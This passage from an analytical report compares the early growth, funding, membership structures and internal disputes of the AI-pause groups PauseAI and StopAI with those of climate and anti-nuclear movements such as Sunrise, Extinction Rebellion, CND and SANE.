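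Lawrence and Jaye both resigned from the leadership in 2021. The next year Sunrise set out to cut its staff from about 100 to about 65, and 29 people took voluntary redundancy, according to its *Sunrise General Movement Update* (2022). Sunrise had hoped for a budget of $20 million and settled for $15 million, more than four times the largest budget PauseAI Global has proposed. Organizers in the hubs lost many of their contacts in the national office. Sunrise also said its people needed time to rest, though it didn't say how many had burned out.

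Sunrise still had money after many of its hubs were gone. One of its legal entities, the Sunrise Movement Education Fund (2024), reported in its tax filing that it had $11.5 million in assets at the end of 2023, down from $14 million a year earlier. The $11.5 million would have covered about nine months of the 2022 budget.

Extinction Rebellion had the opposite structure and still had disputes about who was in charge. In October 2019, activists climbed onto a train at Canning Town in east London, although one former activist told Shadijanova that most members polled beforehand had opposed the idea. The action went ahead because it met the movement's guidelines. Passengers attacked the activists, and only 13% of the British public sympathized with them. PauseAI's revocable licence is meant to prevent this sort of damage.

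Extinction Rebellion co-founder Roger Hallam left the group in 2020, and many who wanted to keep blocking roads followed him into new groups such as Just Stop Oil. PauseAI similarly lost some of its supporters of civil disobedience to StopAI, but at an earlier stage. Extinction Rebellion reviewed its structure in 2020 and later added roles for people who guide newcomers. When it was slightly older than PauseAI is now, it told activists in *XR UK Strategy 2022* (2022) to refocus on affinity groups, the small teams that protest together and look after one another. Extinction Rebellion has survived, and marched against AI with Pull the Plug in December 2026.

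Lawrence and Jaye concluded that members should elect their leaders and have the final say. PauseAI's leaders have concluded nearly the opposite, that a movement run by its members can lose its purpose. Sunrise's later history partly supports this view. According to InfluenceWatch, Sunrise announced in September 2025 that its hubs had approved a broader focus that included campaigning against President Donald Trump. But by then Sunrise had lost many of its volunteers under leaders who had refused them a vote.

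### Is the comparison fair to PauseAI?

The climate groups started with much more experience and outside help. Sunrise's founders had campaigned against pipelines and trained at Momentum, an institute that teaches protest movements how to grow. They also borrowed methods from Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization founded in 1892, rented them an office and gave them grants. Extinction Rebellion's founders had experience in climate campaigns, human rights campaigns and the Occupy protests. Most of PauseAI's early volunteers had never organized anything, and few older groups could teach them how to campaign about AI.

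Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise also didn't have to explain climate change before asking people to protest, because the public had been hearing about it for decades. In October 2018, weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch and Sunrise's sit-in, the United Nations' climate science panel published an alarming report on 1.5°C of warming.

The comparison is biased in PauseAI's favor in one respect. The pandemic stopped the climate groups from meeting in person when they were between one and a half and three years old, which probably lowered their figures at three and a half. PauseAI has had no such interruption.

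The biggest problem with this comparison is that people still study these three organizations because they grew. Gardner and colleagues mention Earth Strike, a third climate movement that began in 2018 alongside Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future. It sought a worldwide general strike, and few people remember it. PauseAI might compare well with groups like that, but researchers seldom survey the crowds at protests that stay small.

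## Comparison with early anti-nuclear organizations

The first campaigns against nuclear weapons resemble PauseAI more closely than the climate groups do in that their supporters feared a new technology could suddenly kill most of humanity and wanted governments to stop it first.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in the United States in June 1957 and campaigned for an international ban on nuclear tests. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in London in February 1958. It soon adopted unilateralism, the demand that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Women Strike for Peace began in 1961 with a day of protests across the United States against nuclear testing.

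SANE reached PauseAI's present age at the end of 1960, CND in August 1961 and Women Strike for Peace in the spring of 1965. Few figures exist for those dates, so the comparison uses figures from the nearest dates available.

### Groups, marches and money

By spring 1960, when CND was two years old, it had 500 adult groups, 160 youth groups, 100 college groups and a full-time organizer for each of its seven regions (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981, *If at first you don’t succeed*). A few months earlier, Allaun had put the number of active groups at 350 in *CND After the Election*. CND was growing quickly, which may explain some of the difference, but Allaun may also have left out the youth and college groups.

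Unlike PauseAI, CND had existing local groups to take over. An older committee against nuclear tests claimed 115 local groups at the end of 1957 and then merged into CND, which registered a hundred branches in the first two weeks of February 1958. Many of these branches were probably existing groups under a new name.

CND's best-known event was a four-day Easter march between London and the nuclear weapons research centre at Aldermaston, 52 miles away. About 10,000 people came to the closing rally in 1958 and an estimated 150,000 in 1961. These figures are rough; estimates for 1960 ranged from 30,000 to 100,000. Only 20,000 people set out on the 1961 march, so most of the crowd joined along the way or at the end. Those 20,000 were still about 20 times the turnout at PauseAI UK's largest march, held when the group was about as old as CND was in 1961.

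PauseAI UK's turnout has nevertheless grown at a faster rate, probably doubling every five to seven months. CND's turnout doubled about every nine months as it rose from 10,000 to 150,000 over three years. CND was so much bigger mainly because it drew 10,000 people within two months of its launch. If PauseAI UK's turnout doubled every seven months from 1,000, it would take almost two years to reach 10,000.

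In 1961 CND had an annual budget of £30,000, well over £500,000 in today's money and more than five times what PauseAI UK costs to run. By 1963 CND was struggling to find £1,000 a month.

*Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) reports that SANE's founders expected to run a small lobbying group, but local activists formed 175 chapters. Kleidman estimates that SANE had 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers, assuming 20 to 40 per chapter. However, twenty per chapter gives 3,500, and elsewhere Kleidman puts SANE's volunteers at 3,000 to 4,000. The estimate is therefore rough, and it isn't tied to a particular year.

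SANE had about 130 chapters representing 25,000 Americans by the summer of 1958, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. That is about 190 people per chapter, so the total probably includes many supporters who did no regular work.

Between 1957 and 1963, SANE had at most 12 paid staff and an annual budget of at most $760,000 in 1984 dollars, roughly $2.4 million today. Its income when it was three and a half years old may have been much lower.

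The usual figure for Women Strike for Peace is 50,000 women in 60 cities on its first day, or about 830 per city. This total presumably combines many local estimates. There is no comparable figure for 1965, and a one-day turnout can't show how many women were still active three and a half years later.

### A campaign without members

People could join a local CND group, but CND didn't officially register national members until 1967, according to a student poster by Plonka. Nobody could say how many members it had at its height.

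CND had no formal membership in 1963, partly because it hoped to win over the Labour Party, which could ban its own members from belonging to particular organizations. Radcliffe, an anarchist who had been active in several CND groups, wrote that year that only fear of such a ban had stopped CND from introducing formal membership. About three-quarters of CND's supporters voted Labour, so CND could have lost many people if Labour had imposed a ban.

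Another reason CND avoided setting formal rules was that it brought together pacifists, Christians, communists, anarchists and Labour politicians. Peers (1963) argued in *The Impasse of CND* that formal rules would force these groups to agree on what CND was for, which might break it up.

The lack of rules also meant that CND's leaders couldn't expel anyone and that supporters had no clear way to hold the leaders to account. In the London district of Marylebone, two rival groups used CND's name. Peers thought this vagueness gave more power to officials than to supporters. In 1962, for example, CND's conference voted to support token strikes, but the executive organized a week of talks with factory workers instead. Two members of the national council resigned in protest.

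Radcliffe had the opposite worry, that a membership list would help leaders get rid of dissenters. PauseAI's chapter members sign a code of conduct, which could raise the same worry.

CND's reasons for finally registering members are less clear. Money was probably one of them, because subscriptions are steadier than collections at shrinking marches. Today CND gets almost all its income from members' subscriptions and special appeals.

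By 1967 CND had missed its best chance to recruit members. It had about 1,500 national members that year, or about 1% of the crowd at the 1961 rally. If 5% of that crowd had joined and stayed, CND would have had about 7,500.

CND still existed when NATO's plan to put new nuclear missiles in Europe set off a second wave of protest, and its national membership grew from about 4,300 in 1979 to 50,000 in 1982. Many local groups started independently in those years and joined CND later, if at all. CND therefore didn't cause the whole revival, but it gave people an established organization to join.

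### The Committee of 100

CND's supporters disagreed about civil disobedience from the start. A small pacifist group, the Direct Action Committee, had organized the first Aldermaston march. In December 1958 its members tried to enter a missile base in Norfolk, and a newspaper accused CND of sabotage. Peace News reports that CND's chair, Canon John Collins, publicly distanced CND from the protest, which angered some supporters. CND's executive then decided that, as far as possible, it would neither repudiate such actions in public nor formally join them.

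CND's leaders still didn't want it to break the law. At the 1959 conference they threatened to resign together if a motion in favour of civil disobedience passed, and the motion lost by 109 votes to 77. CND and the Direct Action Committee did cooperate in January 1960, when the committee held a sit-down at a missile base in Northamptonshire while CND marched past it legally.

This arrangement didn't satisfy Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and CND president. Ralph Schoenman, a young American, persuaded him that civil disobedience could attract thousands of people if a hundred prominent supporters publicly backed it. They formed the Committee of 100 in October 1960. By then a newspaper had published a stray invitation, just before an important Labour vote on nuclear weapons. Collins called the new committee "the greatest possible mistake", and Russell soon resigned as president.

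StopAI also grew out of a dispute over illegal protest, but CND was already a mass movement when its dispute reached a crisis, so the Committee of 100 could recruit from tens of thousands of marchers. Ordinary supporters also stayed on friendlier terms than the leaders did, and CND's 1961 conference congratulated the committee on its first demonstration.

The committee asked people to pledge in advance and planned to go ahead only if at least 2,000 did, a number it reached for February 1961. Bulkeley and colleagues say 1,200 people then sat down outside the Ministry of Defence, while Peace News puts the number at around 4,000. The pledges were a sensible way to protect volunteers from risking arrest in a tiny group, a protection that StopAI's blockade of OpenAI did not offer.

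| Year | Closing rally of CND's Easter march | Committee of 100 sit-downs |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 10,000 | |
| 1959 | 15,000 to 20,000 | |
| 1960 | 30,000 to 100,000 | |
| 1961 | 150,000 | 12,000 people turned out in London in September, with 1,314 arrests |
| 1962 | About the same as 1961 | September sit-down cancelled, with about 3,900 of 7,000 pledges |
| 1963 | Lower | |
| 1964 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 300 arrests at Ruislip air base |

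The figures in the table come from Bulkeley and colleagues. Arrests in London in September 1961 equalled less than 1% of that year's Easter crowd. If the same share of the roughly 1,000 people at PauseAI UK's November march were willing to be arrested, a British version of StopAI could count on about nine people.

The committee's decline began in December 1961, when its main aim changed from attracting publicity to obstructing air bases. It called for 50,000 people at Wethersfield in Essex, but only about 600 sat down there and about 2,200 nationwide. Police had arrested six organizers the day before. Five later received 18 months in prison and the sixth a year.

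The committee's membership also changed quickly. After the September 1961 protests, less than a year after its first meeting, it replaced 51 members who had dropped out. That was about half the committee, similar to the turnover rate among PauseAI's team leaders. But some of the original hundred were celebrities who had lent their names and never came to a second meeting, so the committee lost fewer than 51 regular workers. It dissolved in 1968.

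Many later CND officials believed that the sit-downs also shrank the organization. Bulkeley and colleagues call this a myth and argue that publicity from the sit-downs brought more people to the Easter marches. As revolutionary socialists, they had little sympathy for CND's cautious leaders, but the dates support their argument. The 1962 march was as large as the previous one, even though it followed the biggest sit-downs and the first long prison sentences.

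The sit-downs may also have reduced public support for unilateralism, which fell while the committee was most active, though Labour's decision to drop the policy in 1961 is another possible explanation. Peers thought the committee's failure had probably disillusioned many of the most active campaigners. If so, the main damage was the loss of experienced organizers, which wouldn't immediately show up in march attendance.

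CND also declined after 1962 for other reasons. The Cuban missile crisis that October left many campaigners feeling powerless, and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests met one of their demands. By the mid-1960s many young activists had turned to the Vietnam War.

### SANE and the search for communists

SANE lost volunteers because its leaders tried to keep communists out. In May 1960, shortly before SANE held a rally at Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd began investigating whether communists had infiltrated its New York branch. Falzone (2012), in *Communism and Anticommunism*, dates the rally to 1961 but describes the same events.

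SANE's leaders wanted the American establishment to take them seriously, so they excluded communists and made the New York chapters apply for new charters rather than resist Dodd. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, SANE's own inquiries found that some members had communist ties.

Falzone reports that many people left SANE for more radical groups, such as the Student Peace Union. Kleidman also says that many volunteers left, and that some gave up peace work, in some cases moving to the civil rights movement. Neither says how many people or chapters SANE lost.

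Of the 24 witnesses questioned in secret at the hearings, nine chaired local SANE groups in New York and invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. By Kleidman's method, those nine groups had 180 to 360 volunteers, or about 5% of SANE's total. SANE could have lost many more volunteers than that, because the new rules also offended people whom nobody suspected of being communists.

SANE's leaders could argue that respectability justified intervening in the New York chapters. Norman Cousins, a SANE founder, later acted as an unofficial go-between for the United States and the Soviet Union when the test ban talks stalled, according to EBSCO. But Cousins was a well-known magazine editor and might have had this role even if SANE had not intervened.

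Women Strike for Peace responded differently when the House Committee on Un-American Activities held three days of hearings in December 1962 on communist influence in peace groups, particularly this one. Dagmar Wilson, one of its founders, testified that she could not control who joined its protests and did not want to. A loose network could take this position more easily than SANE, which had official chapters and could be blamed for what they did.

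PauseAI had a similar problem when it had to explain its connection to the suspect in the attack on Altman's home. But it was distancing itself from someone accused of a violent crime, whereas SANE was judging volunteers by their political ties. A rule against violence is much less likely to drive out useful volunteers than a test of their other beliefs.

### Do young organizations die more often?

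In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that new organizations are more likely to fail than older ones, which he called the "liability of newness". Their members are still learning their jobs, often have to invent those jobs first, and may not yet trust one another. New organizations also lack established relationships with funders and other outsiders. All of this applies to PauseAI, which has already replaced its leadership structure once and in mid-2026 had enough money for only a few months.

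Young organizations can close at a higher rate than old ones even if no organization becomes more secure with age. Suppose a hundred new groups include 50 fragile ones, each with a 50% chance of closing every year, and 50 sturdy ones, each with a 10% chance. In the first year 30 groups close, leaving 25 fragile and 45 sturdy. Each group's risk stays the same, but the overall rate falls from 30% to 24% in the second year and 19% in the third because fragile groups make up a shrinking share of the survivors.

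*Paradise Lost* (2009) tested the effects of age on American communes from 1609 to 1965. It found strong evidence that communes benefited from maturing but suffered from growing old. It also found that they benefited when their type of organization became better established. If the same is true of protest groups, PauseAI is at a disadvantage because it is young and an unfamiliar kind of organization. The comparison is imperfect because few PauseAI volunteers live together, although StopAI's early members did.

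American peace organizations at the end of the Cold War provide evidence closer to PauseAI's situation. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo studied the closure of these groups in *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995). In 1988 the great majority were small and had very little money, and a substantial share were less than seven years old. By 1992 the movement had shrunk sharply. The effects of age, size and formal structure are hard to separate because new groups are also likely to be poor and informal. Researchers have to compare young and old groups with similar budgets and structures before they can attribute a closure to a group's youth.

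In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996) found that some peace organizations moved between 1988 and 1992 from demands such as a nuclear freeze to broader ones about international cooperation. They argue that this change helped organizations keep going between waves of protest. PauseAI's leaders regard such broadening as a danger, and the history of the Committee of 100 gives their view some support. In its last years, the Committee took up so many other causes that one of its officers complained of going in 12 directions at once.

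CND, SANE and Women Strike for Peace all survived their early years, but people remember them partly because they survived, so they are weak evidence against the liability of newness. The Direct Action Committee lasted only four years and had to pay off £650 in fines before it closed.

An organization can also lose almost everyone involved without closing, so closing dates alone don't show how many volunteers it kept. After the test ban treaty, a few paid staff and a handful of volunteer chapters kept SANE going, and few of its volunteers were left by the mid-1960s. In 1987 it merged with the Nuclear Freeze campaign, which had built its support through churches and town meetings.

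Kleidman's comparison suggests that local groups last longer when they can run themselves. Many SANE chapters stayed strong after SANE's national office began to decline. The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936–37 had almost 1,700 chapters, but most consisted of one or two people carrying out the national office's plans, and all the chapters closed when that office did. PauseAI France is the PauseAI chapter most like SANE's self-directed ones.

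### The eight organizations side by side

For each group, the table below gives the figure from closest to three and a half years after its founding or, for protests, the largest known turnout up to about that age. StopAI was about two years old in mid-2026. Blank cells mean no reliable figure exists.

| Organization | Local groups | Active volunteers | Largest protest | Annual budget or spending |
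|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | | About 100 in Britain, mid-2026 | About 1,000, London, November 2026 | About $200,000 for PauseAI Global, average since 2023 |
| StopAI | | About 20 at press conferences, mid-2026 | | |
| Extinction Rebellion (Britain) | 420 registered, June 2021 | | Thousands, London, April 2019 | About £500,000 on basic activities, undated |
| Sunrise Movement | 336, 2021 | Nearly 7,000, 2021 | 1,500, Washington, December 2018 | $15 million, 2022 |
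| Fridays for Future | | | 7.6 million worldwide, September 2019 | |
| CND | 760, including youth and college groups, spring 1960 | | 150,000, London, Easter 1961 | £30,000, 1961 |
| SANE | 175, between 1957 and 1963 | 3,000 to 7,000, between 1957 and 1963 | | At most $760,000 in 1984 dollars |
| Women Strike for Peace | | | 50,000 across 60 cities, 1961 | |
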